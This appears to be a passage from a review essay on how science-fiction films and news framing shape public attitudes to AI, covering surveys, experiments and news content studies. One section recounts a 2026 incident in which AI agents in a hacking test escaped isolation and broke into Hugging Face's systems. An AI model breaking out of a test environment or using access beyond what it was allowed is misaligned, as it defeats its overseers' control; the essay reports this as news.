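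*The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, a review by Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024), covers two further surveys. In the first, Liang and Lee (2017) measured fear of autonomous robots and AI in a nationally representative sample of about 1,500 people. Those who watched science fiction were more afraid, but the correlation was only 0.06. If half of the population watched a lot of science fiction and half were afraid, that correlation would mean that 53% of the heavy viewers were afraid, compared with 47% of the others. In a sample this large, even a difference this small can be statistically significant.

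In the other survey, by Nader and colleagues (2022), people who got information about AI from entertainment media were 1.39 times as likely to believe that AI could take their jobs and 1.39 times as likely to believe that it could carry out surveillance, according to Duan and colleagues. Neither belief involves loss of control, since an obedient machine could do both. A person could also believe that AI can do these things without being worried.

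### Why fans differ from other people

The positive associations don't show that films reassure anybody, because they could come from self-selection by people who love technology.

The Delaware survey contains a hint of this. Among people who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, 63% supported developing AI, compared with 51% of people who didn't. The gap between science-fiction viewers and non-viewers was also 12 percentage points. Using a voice assistant may make people like AI, but people who already like new technology are also more likely to use one.

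Horstmann and Krämer measured enthusiasm for technology directly. Enthusiasts scored higher on a combined measure of experience with robots, in which knowledge of fictional robots had the most weight, and they were less anxious about humanlike robots. People who remembered more friendly fictional robots were also significantly less anxious, but this relation became about a third weaker and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for enthusiasm and confidence with technology. Interest in technology therefore probably explains some of the apparent comfort people took from friendly fictional robots.

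Watching science fiction is also linked to enthusiasm for technologies that don't exist. *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* (Brewer and Cuddy, 2025) asked 1,015 Americans about uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more supportive of both, even after adjustments for age, income, interest in science and technology news and other differences. Each step up in viewing went with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading, on a scale from 0 to 4, and 0.16 points more for altering planets.

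Mind uploading often goes badly on screen. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man imprisons copies of people's minds as servants, and in another, visitors repeatedly subject a copied mind to virtual electrocution. Enthusiasts may enjoy such stories without accepting the warning. Even a frightening film may also make a technology exciting by showing it at work, an idea Brewer and Cuddy take from the film scholar David Kirby. Kirby's example is *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film that increased enthusiasm for virtual reality. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because participants answered it only once.

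The survey also has no question about support for AI. Brewer and Cuddy cite the 2022 paper as evidence that science-fiction viewers support AI more, but the relation is clear only in the unadjusted figures on the press page. They also cite a study by Young and Carpenter (2018) in which science-fiction viewers had more reservations about robotics.

Self-selection could also hide a harmful effect. Suppose that fans would rate their worry about AI at 4 out of 10 if they had never seen a film, other people would rate it at 5, and films add one point to the fans' worry. Both groups would then score 5, and a survey would find no relation. Researchers could reveal the effect by adjusting for enthusiasm, but only if they had measured it well. Following technology news is only a rough measure of enthusiasm, because some people follow the news out of worry.

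### What people say influenced them

Asking people whether films influenced them measures only whether they believe so. In one survey, 67.5% of students said yes, but they can't know whether they are right, because they can't tell from memory what they would think about AI if they had never seen the films. The answer also doesn't show the direction of the influence, since a student whom *Wall-E* made fond of robots and another whom *The Terminator* made afraid of them would both say yes.

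For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25, excluding anyone studying science or engineering. They could compare students' answers about whether science fiction had influenced them with what the students said in the rest of the interview. Only eight said it had not, and seven of those eight had brought up science fiction themselves. Of the 60 students, 50 mentioned science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it.

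Mentioning a film doesn't prove that it influenced someone, so the seven may have been right about themselves. One student, asked to imagine a very bad future, answered, "Like the Matrix!" This may just be a quick way to describe an idea the student would have had anyway. The same student said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* came to mind first, but that on reflection such a future was not going to happen.

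Vicsek and Pinter therefore asked students separately what they could imagine and what they expected. Most could describe a terrible future more easily and in more detail than a good one, often with the help of a film. But they generally thought the films exaggerated, and placed anything similar 100 to 200 years away. Most thought science fiction contained some truth, while only six called it entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. A few had become more favourable to AI because they found the films too negative. If these students are typical, films affect which disasters people can picture much more than which ones they expect. But the study covered only a small group of students in one city, so it can't show how common this is.

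The interviews also show why exposure is hard to measure. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Students who never watched science fiction had learned its plots from jokes, the internet and other people. A survey that records how often people watch would classify these students as unexposed, even though they know that Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would then partly mean comparing people who learned the same story in different ways.

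### A review of nine studies

Duan and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion than these surveys justify. They write in their abstract that negative portrayals "significantly increase fear and anxiety towards AI" and hinder its acceptance, especially among the young. They include nine studies in the abstract and the table of results but refer to eight in the text.

Most of the nine didn't measure whether people who saw more science fiction feared AI more. One is a philosophical book about whether machines can have rights and duties, one describes using science fiction to teach ethics, one sorts 300 works into hopes and fears, and one analyses 292 news articles about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. None of these four can show how a film affects its viewers. The claim about young people rests on the teaching and AlphaGo studies, neither of which compares young people with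 older ones.

One of the review's remaining entries, credited to Lichocki and colleagues (2011), is probably a duplicate of Liang and Lee's survey. The entry describes a survey of Americans' fear of autonomous robots and AI, but the Lichocki article in the reference list is titled "The ethical landscape of robotics". The subject and the name of the fear scale both match Liang and Lee's survey. If the entry is a duplicate, the review's only figures for the relation between science fiction and beliefs about AI are Liang and Lee's correlation of 0.06 and the results of Nader and colleagues.

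The search favoured papers reporting negative effects, because its terms included "Impact of Negative Stereotypes" and "Consequences of Negative Stereotypes", which a researcher who had found no effect would be less likely to use. The review also excluded conference papers, such as the one by Riek and colleagues, and it omits the surveys by Horstmann and Krämer and by Brewer and colleagues, although both appeared in journals during the years it covers. The 2022 survey in particular would have made the review's conclusion much harder to defend.

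### What the correlations allow

| Study | People | Exposure | Attitude | Relation | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riek and colleagues | 287 | Robot films seen | Negative attitudes to robots | r = −0.28 | None |
| Horstmann and Krämer | 433 | Robot villains remembered | Expecting robots to turn on humans | +0.08 points per villain (scale 1–5) | Friendly robots remembered, reports, contact, attitude to technology |
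| Banks | 410 (about 49 in this test) | Robot characters remembered | Judgements of a real robot | Not detectable | None |
| Liang and Lee | About 1,500 | Watching science fiction | Fear of autonomous robots and AI | r = 0.06 | None for this figure |
| Brewer and colleagues | 1,017 in the test of change | Frequency of science-fiction viewing | Change in support for AI | +0.02 points per step (scale 0–4), not detectable | Earlier attitude, news, politics, age and others |

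Together, these surveys make it unlikely that people who watch a lot of science fiction are much more hostile to robots or AI than people who don't. Watching it could still have a small effect on fear and a somewhat larger one on the expectation that machines will rebel. That expectation is closer to what the claim about HAL requires, but the evidence for it comes from a single pre-ChatGPT survey about robots. People who now use chatbots daily have another source for their opinions, and the students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed in 2024–25 relied less on films than the earlier group did.

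A much larger effect could exist without appearing in any of these correlations. If *The Terminator* had raised everybody's worry by one point, even among people who know it only from jokes, viewers and non-viewers would still have the same average. To detect such an effect, researchers would need people who had never come across the idea of a machine revolt, and there may be hardly any in the countries surveyed. Experiments can avoid part of this problem by showing some people a new story.

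The surveys also can't show whether an unexplained motive makes any difference. Horstmann and Krämer gave participants one point for remembering the robots of *I, Robot*, which carry out VIKI's plan to protect humanity, and one for remembering HAL, whose motive the 1968 film doesn't explain. The score didn't depend on why participants thought either machine killed.

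## What experiments with fiction have found

The few experiments that use stories about machines provide little evidence that such stories make the average person more afraid of real machines, and one story made people more comfortable with the robot it was about. Most of these experiments are small. No experiment described here compared views on loss of control between a group shown a film about a machine revolt and a group shown an unrelated film.

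### Reminders of killer robots

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, call them "killer robots". Newspapers illustrate the subject with pictures of Terminators. Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018) and explain the results in an article for Good Authority.

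Young and Carpenter asked everyone in their sample for their opinion of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample went through the list before giving their opinions, so for them the titles served as a *prime*, a reminder that may influence later answers. Young and Carpenter also tested whether opinions changed when the questions called the weapons "killer robots".

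Neither the reminder nor the name made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that support for a ban campaign didn't depend on whether the question used its name, the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", or a neutral description. With about 500 people in each half of the sample, Young and Carpenter would probably have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations but could easily have missed one of 0.1.

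Their answer was nevertheless "yes and no", because people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if they had gone through the list first. The first result is only a correlation. The second is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But it appeared only among the keenest fans, and a result confined to a small subgroup is more likely to be a fluke. It also conflicts with Shrum and colleagues' finding that drawing attention to television removed the gap between heavy and light viewers. Perhaps television viewers took the reminder as a warning to discount what they had seen, while science-fiction fans think they can learn something about weapons from the films.

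When respondents explained their opinions in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave philosophical, moral and tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans oppose autonomous weapons mostly because of the weapons themselves. That is plausible, although the films could have influenced people years before any reminder of them. People can also oppose autonomous weapons without fearing a machine revolt, since a drone that kills exactly the people its army intends to kill is under control.

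Pictures from films had a similarly weak effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in the March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans that also supplied Brewer and colleagues' figures on viewing habits. Before saying how much they supported AI, some respondents saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film. Others saw two virtual assistants, two real household robots or no picture. Respondents also read a statement that AI could solve many of the world's problems, a statement that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither.

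The pictures made no detectable difference on average, but the statements made a small one. People who read the hopeful statement scored 2.59 on the scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.41 for those who read the alarming one. Neither group differed detectably from people who read no statement.

The combination of picture and statement did affect support, but it accounted for only about 1% of the variation. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains and read about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the virtual assistants and read the hopeful statement. These were the lowest and highest of sixteen groups of about 121 people each, and the two extremes would differ by about 0.3 points on average even if neither pictures nor statements had any effect. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that the pictures alone may have been too unfamiliar or ambiguous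 to sway respondents. If they are right, a picture of the Terminator influences people mainly when it illustrates a claim that someone else is making.

### Showing people a robot story

For *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed students an entire film, because a reminder that takes a few seconds is a poor substitute for a story. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, a comedy about a thief and his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which three journalists investigate a man who claims to be building a time machine. The films were well matched. Both are science-fiction films from the summer of 2012, last less than an hour and a half, and had the same IMDb rating, and students found them equally absorbing. The researchers excluded six people who had already seen or heard of one of the films.

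The students answered questions straight after the film and again about 16 days later. On five-point scales, they rated how clear an idea they had of robots that care for the elderly, how well such robots fitted their principles, and how willing they would be to use one.

| Measure | Effect straight after the film | Effect about 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Clear idea of care robots | +1.00 | +0.97 |
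| Willingness to use one | +0.16 | +0.12 |

The film gave students a much clearer idea of care robots, and the gain lasted. This isn't very surprising, since one of the statements was that they could name several chores such robots might do, and half the students had just watched one at work for an hour and a half. The effect on willingness could be due to chance. Its margin of error is about half a point either way, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

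Appel and colleagues still argue that the film indirectly made students more willing to use a robot. Each extra point of clarity in students' idea of the robots went with a 0.38-point higher rating of how well robots fitted their principles, and each extra point on that rating went with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying these effects along the chain gives 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79, or 0.30. But the total effect was only 0.16, and the part that bypassed both clarity and principles was 0.03, so the remaining routes must have reduced willingness by about 0.17. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a robot may also put people off. The later links in the chain are also only correlations. A student who already liked robots might have reported both a clear idea of them and a willingness to use one, regardless of the film.

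The robot in *Robot & Frank* is helpful and likeable, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story presenting a technology as "a dangerous result of human hubris" might have a more negative effect. Their experiment shows that a film can give people a lasting idea of what a robot does, but it does not show whether a frightening film would cause lasting fear.

In an experiment at a technology museum in Austria, reading a short story changed how people felt about a robot they were about to meet. Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, introduced 75 people to Telenoid, a humanlike robot the size of a puppet. Beforehand, some read a story with Telenoid as the main character, others read a factual leaflet about it, and the rest read nothing. According to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015), the person operating the robot didn't know who had read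 what, and so couldn't treat the groups differently.

People who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie than the other two groups did. They also found it more appealing and more humanlike, and this greater humanness statistically accounted for the difference in eeriness. In Stein and Ohler's experiment, by contrast, computer characters became eerier when people credited them with spontaneous feelings. The results may differ because a story makes a strange machine familiar as well as humanlike. Mara and Appel didn't test this explanation, but it would fit the idea that people are uneasy about what they can't explain.

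Telenoid is a weak stand-in for HAL, however, because it transmits the voice, expressions and gestures of a human operator. The visitors were talking to a person through an odd-looking robot. The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, and all the readers read the same story.

In *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Brandt showed 102 American students parts of a much darker story, the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", about copied minds kept as servants. One group saw a copy discover what she was. A second group also saw her trainer break her resistance with weeks of sensory deprivation, and a third saw both scenes and then saw her running her owner's household.

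Students who saw all three parts felt more sympathy and concern for her than those who saw only the discovery. But the groups didn't differ on whether humanity would be better off with such AI, whether people should be allowed to own it, or how likely it was ever to exist. Gerrig and Prentice's distinction would predict this, since the students learned something about one character and kept it separate from their beliefs about the world. Every group watched more than four minutes of video, though, so if the opening scene had already changed everyone's views, Brandt's comparison would have missed it. Another 67 people began the survey but didn't finish it, and they may have reacted differently.

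Average attitudes can also stay the same while individuals' attitudes move further apart. *AI trust and AI fears* (Polonski, 2018) describes a December 2017 study in which Polonski and his colleagues asked people about automation before and after they watched films such as *The Terminator*, *Her* and *Ex Machina*. Optimists became keener to hand everyday tasks to an AI assistant and sceptics became warier, whether the film portrayed AI positively or negatively. Polonski attributes this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Grundke and colleagues found a similar split when they presented robots as having minds.

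If Polonski is right, films affect attitudes to AI, but the usual claim about HAL is still wrong because the direction of the effect depends on the viewer. However, his article gives no sample size or effect size and doesn't mention a control group. Answering the same questions twice might have been enough to make people's answers more definite. The result would be important if somebody reproduced it with a control film and published the numbers.

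Very few experiments since the release of ChatGPT seem to have shown people an AI film and then measured their trust, fear or support for regulation. Researchers have continued to study science fiction for other reasons. Free Malaysia Today's *How 'Black Mirror' could make you feel more connected to humanity* (2025) describes Chinese research, with more than 2,000 participants, on awe and a sense of connection with other people. Such feelings might affect how someone thinks about AI, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

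### Dystopias without robots

Researchers have better evidence about fictional tyranny. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It’s the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with *The Hunger Games*, in which a government forces teenagers to fight to the death on television and the heroine becomes a symbol of revolt. Some participants read a passage from the book and watched film clips, while a control group had no story. Everyone then rated how far various actions are justified against a government that people perceive as unjust, from 0 for never to 100 for always. The averages for the 550 people in the main comparison were:

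| Action | *The Hunger Games* | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Damaging property | 34 | 28 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

Reading a few pages of dystopian fiction and watching some clips made people somewhat more accepting of political violence, though most still thought it was rarely justified. In one of the experiments, fiction influenced this attitude more than news did. Another group read and watched news about real protests in Thailand, where riot police used tear gas and water cannons. Brewminate's *How dystopian narratives can incite real world radicalism* reports that the news group was no more willing to justify violence than the control group, and that the *Hunger Games* group scored about 7 to 8 points higher than the news group.

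These experiments are the best evidence here that a dystopian story can change a political attitude. But the attitude was a moral one, about what people may do to an unjust government, and the question described a situation much like the story's. Jones and Paris didn't ask whether such a government was likely to come to power. They did measure trust in politicians, which many people would expect a dystopia to reduce, but it barely differed between the groups (39 and 37 out of 100).

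The plot of a story is an unreliable guide to what audiences learn from it. *The Hunger Games* is full of corrupt rulers, but it changed how readers viewed rebels. Viewers of *Ex Machina* might similarly leave with stronger views about what a captive is justified in doing to escape than about how dangerous robots are.

### Two disaster films

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, when ABC broadcast it in November 1983. Schools and churches had organised discussions, and the network followed the film with a studio debate. The large audience and organised discussion made the broadcast a strong test of whether a single film can change public opinion outside a laboratory. In *Before and After "The Day After"* (1986), William Adams and colleagues compared polls from just before and just after the broadcast and found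 almost no change in opinion about nuclear weapons policy.

Perhaps opinions had little room to change, since most Americans already knew that nuclear war would be terrible, and seeing it vividly on film didn't help them judge whether building more missiles would make it less likely. Opinion polls can also miss changes in how often people think about a subject. Still, polls before and after the broadcast include people who only heard about the film from others, so they avoid one problem with comparing viewers and non-viewers.

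In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), climate change brings on a new ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans in the weeks after its release for *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). Among those who had seen the film, 83% were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Some of the difference may be self-selection, since people who worry about the climate had more reason to see it. Only about one adult in ten had seen the film, so even if it caused the whole difference, the share of all adults who were concerned would have risen by about one percentage point, which is too small a change for most polls to detect.

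*Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), by Thomas Lowe and colleagues, surveyed cinema audiences in Britain before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Afterwards, viewers were more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, such as radioactive waste, but they thought climate change was less likely to cause extreme events. The film may have led viewers to associate such events with Hollywood, or made the events look too extreme to take seriously.

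A film can therefore make people worry more about an event while making them think it less likely. If *The Terminator* worked the same way, it could make people more uneasy about AI while making a machine revolt seem more far-fetched. This pattern would fit Vicsek and Pinter's students, who could picture a terrible future in detail but mostly didn't expect one.

It isn't clear how long the extra concern lasted. Leiserowitz questioned people within weeks of the release, and Lowe and colleagues describe the change as short-term.

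### One film and a lifetime of others

Most experiments measure attitudes within minutes of the story, which may exaggerate its effect, though the evidence on this is mixed. *Robot & Frank* gave students a clearer idea of care robots, and this hardly faded in two weeks. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found that a story's influence grew over a similar period, perhaps because people forgot where they had come across its claims. Two weeks is still very short compared with the half-century over which HAL is supposed to have shaped public attitudes.

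A bigger difficulty is that participants in these experiments have already seen many other stories about machines. Suppose the first film about a murderous computer raises a person's worry by 1 point out of ten, and each further film adds half as much as the one before. Three films together raise it by 1.75 points. If a researcher recruits people who have seen three and shows half of them a fourth, the two groups will differ by only 0.125 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the researcher would need about 4,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A researcher with a smaller sample would probably conclude that such films have no effect, although the earlier films had already raised everyone's worry considerably.

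Leaving out people who know the film, as Appel and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because someone who has never heard of *Robot & Frank* has almost certainly heard of R2-D2. Researchers can compare people with more and less previous exposure, as Jones and Paris did with *The Hunger Games*. They found no significant difference in how much the extract moved the two groups. But for violent action, the margin of error on that difference was about 12 points either way, while the effect itself was about 7. So the effect could almost disappear, or more than double, among people who already know the story.

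Science fiction may also influence beliefs less than findings about realistic stories suggest. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by David Rapp and others (2014), in which people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story had a fantastic setting. Readers apparently find it easier to keep a fantastic world separate from their own than a realistic one. A story about a spaceship travelling to Jupiter probably falls somewhere between the two.

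### The untested part of the claim

None of these experiments varies only whether the audience learns the machine's motive, and no published experiment appears to. An unpublished thesis, or a robot study that describes the question in other terms, could have been missed. The hypothesis that unexplained motives make machines more frightening still depends on indirect evidence, such as the experiments in which people attributed more mind to unpredictable gadgets.

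The stories in the existing experiments are also poor material for testing the effect of unexplained motives, because most of them explain the motive. The robot in *Robot & Frank* has the job of looking after Frank's health, and it helps with the burglaries because planning them keeps him active. In "White Christmas", the audience sees the trainer break the digital copy's will. Bingaman and colleagues put Skynet in the same set of pictures as Ultron, which takes its instruction to keep the peace much too far. Skynet's motive is unexplained in *The Terminator* (1984) but explained in *Terminator 2* (1991).

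The second *Terminator* film has both a friendly Terminator and an explanation for the war, so if its audience were less frightened than the first film's, either could be the reason. Showing *2001* with and without Simonson's scene would avoid this problem.

Even then, someone who hears that officials ordered HAL to lie may feel sorry for it, and sympathy could reduce fear whether or not the motive makes sense. To separate the effect of sympathy from that of understanding, researchers could film a third version of *2001* with a scene of the same length that makes HAL sympathetic without explaining its behavior, such as one where it remembers its first lessons with its instructor. If that scene reduced fear as much as Simonson's theory did, the explanation itself would have made no difference.

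## How news reports frame AI with borrowed stories

A person who has never watched *The Terminator* can still read about Skynet in a newspaper. If reporters explain real AI by comparing it with film machines, a film could affect the attitudes of people who never saw it. Whether it does depends on how often reporters make such comparisons and whether the comparisons change readers' beliefs.

### One event in two reports

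Entman's *Framing* (1993) gives the usual definition of a frame. A frame makes parts of a subject "more salient" and so suggests what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it (quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*).

In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Here are two invented reports of the event:

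| | A machine that turned on its makers | A fault in a company's test |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "OpenAI's agents go rogue" | "OpenAI fails to seal off hacking test" |
| Problem | AI systems escape control | A company ran a dangerous test badly |
| Cause | The agents decided to attack | The barriers around the test didn't hold |
| Judgement | AI can't be trusted | OpenAI was careless |
| Remedy | Stop building such systems | Inspect the tests |

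The rogue-agents report could leave out the hacking test and still be accurate in every sentence. Its readers would then know that the agents attacked a company but not that someone had given them a hacking task, so the agents' motive would be as unexplained as Skynet's in the 1984 film. Readers of the other report would at least know to look to the test for an explanation.

### Whether AI coverage is mostly frightening

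Researchers who have counted news articles about AI mostly do not find relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". According to Nieman Lab, computer scientists and technologists complain in private about such coverage.

The longest count of AI news coverage, Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), covers the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. Fast and Horvitz paid online workers to rate more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

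The workers also marked paragraphs about loss of control, a category that Fast and Horvitz illustrated with "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". The share of AI articles that raised this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. But it began very low, and the workers found only 231 mentions in the whole period. Some of those were probably mistakes, because a mention counted even if only one of three workers marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked the same rule on paragraphs about military uses, about one label in five was wrong.

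If films had introduced the fear of losing control of AI to the newspaper's coverage, references to science fiction might have increased with it. Fast and Horvitz's evidence on this is mixed. The newspaper's keyword "science fiction" was most closely associated with AI in the early 1990s, long before the fear became common, but they also report that the role of AI in fiction became a more frequent subject over time. The later articles they quote mention warnings from real people, such as a group of computer scientists in 2009 and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in 2015.

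Other early counts gave similar results. In a small study of three newspapers and a cable news network for a 2018 thesis, Obozintsev found that most stories portrayed AI positively, although "Pandora's box" was one of the two most common frames. Summaries of this research can make press coverage sound more negative than it was. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes the *New York Times* as moving from largely optimistic to more critical coverage, but in the original study optimistic coverage remained more common than pessimistic coverage throughout. The review also cites Garvey and Maskal (2020) in support of this shift, although they deny in their title that the news has a negative bias against AI.

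Newspaper headlines about AI became more negative after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo described in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). The study used an index of "AI anxiety", which measures how far headlines depict AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of human control. That is close to describing a machine with an unexplained motive. The index rose after ChatGPT's release, and regional newspapers contributed most to the increase. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil were more critical of AI between June 2020 and September 2023 than researchers had assumed.

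Critical coverage need not be about machines that disobey. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. With the help of a language model, they found harms from AI in 12,385 of them, or about 40%, and sorted the harms into seven categories. An article could fall into several. These were the five most common categories in the American articles that reported a harm:

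| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental, such as inequality | 37.3% |
| Misuse, such as disinformation and cyber-attacks | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| Safety failures and limitations of AI systems | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

Loss of control falls under safety failures. If the American share held in all six countries, about 8% of the 31,252 articles would mention a safety failure (20% of 40%). Fewer would mention loss of control, because the category also covers systems that are merely unreliable. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilisation. Two Americans who follow the news equally closely could have read quite different amounts about a machine revolt. However, Allaham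 and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so subscribers may have read different coverage.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked whether gloomy AI coverage reflects a particular worry about AI. They used two language models to state the moral of 8,924 articles about AI that 12 English-language news organisations published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American stories had more morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias than stories from China, India and the Middle East. Greed and exploitation are human faults, so a cautionary story about AI may well be about a company.

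About 33% of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American coverage of other subjects was even more negative. Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that matched their search but weren't mainly about AI, and 41% of the North American ones were negative. North American AI articles were 15 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to have a cautionary moral, and this gap shrank to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was. Most, but not all, of the extra caution is therefore associated with the generally more negative tone of North American news.

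The belief that AI coverage is mostly frightening was therefore wrong up to the autumn of 2024, at least for the outlets in these studies. The two most recent papers use articles from 2022 to 2024, so they can't show how the incidents of 2026 changed the coverage. An average over all articles also gives a report about a new chip the same weight as a front-page warning that far more people read.

### How often reporters mention films

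None of these studies counts references to films in the text or film stills beside it, yet researchers make confident statements about both. Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott (2021) write in *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots* that the popular press "typically" illustrates AI with threatening robots such as the Terminator, but they give no figures or source. Nieman Lab confirms only that some articles about killer robots appear with such a picture.

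Studies of alarming articles can't show how often AI news in general refers to films, because those articles are the most likely to do so and would give too high a figure. Horvathova's dissertation at the London School of Economics, for example, examines how science fiction enters British news about AI as a threat to humanity. A proper count would need a random sample of AI news. It would also have to record the purpose of each reference, since a reporter may mention *The Terminator* to say that a system resembles Skynet or that it doesn't.

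Film references also come from the people reporters quote. Reynolds (2023) describes how American defence officials use popular culture to explain the stakes and risks of military AI. If an official tells journalists that a new drone is not a Terminator, the word "Terminator" will probably appear in the article.

Scientists have also used films to frame AI. In May 2014, Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in the *Independent* that opened with *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas. In it, a dying researcher's mind is uploaded to a computer and becomes enormously powerful. The four wrote that the film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but that doing so might be "our worst mistake in history". They used the film to get readers' attention, but their argument doesn't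 depend on its plot. They wrote that the effect of AI would depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. Some readers may have remembered only the film, which the newspaper also put in the headline.

### Films in the news of 2026

*AI might be watching you* (2026), an Associated Press film guide published by ABC News, shows how journalists now use the films. It quotes James Cameron's "I warned you guys", opens by saying that AI is taking over the world "in the metaphorical sense — for now, at least", and calls *The Terminator* a prophecy. This is partly a joke, and the guide also covers films about different dangers, such as *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), in which the head of a technology company admits that giving people's stolen data to a hyper-intelligent AI was a bad idea.

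On 20 September 2026, after a week of warnings from people inside AI companies, National Public Radio broadcast *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, a discussion of killer-AI films. It included a clip of Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, saying that a rogue AI could "utterly dominate us". The presenter, Scott Detrow, said this made him think of *The Matrix*. He had also been thinking about *The Terminator* for two years because of the growing use of AI in drones in Ukraine.

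The science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel chose *Ex Machina*. At the end of the film, he said, "you don't know what the AI has been thinking the entire time". He then compared Ava, the film's AI, with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, whose messages he found "zany" and weird. He said nobody had told them to do it, but they had been given a task and this was how they went about it. He called this "sci-fi coming to life".

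Journalists retelling a film can make an AI's motive more mysterious than it was on screen. *Ex Machina* gives Ava good reasons to escape, but a listener to the broadcast who hadn't seen the film would learn mainly that nobody knew what she was thinking. The Associated Press guide similarly describes HAL as "maliciously" killing the astronauts while its purposes remain hidden, and doesn't mention HAL's secret orders. Both the guide and the broadcast do mention the attempt to pull the plug on Skynet, which explains its attack in *Terminator 2*.

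The broadcast also shows why it is hard to tell what makes people worry about AI. Detrow and Brumfiel were responding to real warnings and a real break-in, which had reminded them of the films. Neither treated the films as forecasts. Detrow didn't think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos, and Brumfiel said he didn't know that a *Terminator* scenario was coming "just yet". A listener might come away worried by the news, by the films or by the remark that nobody knows how AI works.

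### Experiments with headlines

In the largest experiments on AI news, researchers varied the text but did not include films. Some critics of extinction warnings argue that the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

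One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI (catastrophes for humanity, such as extinction). A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

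The table shows how people who read about existential risks differed from the control group. The third experiment repeated questions from the other two.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
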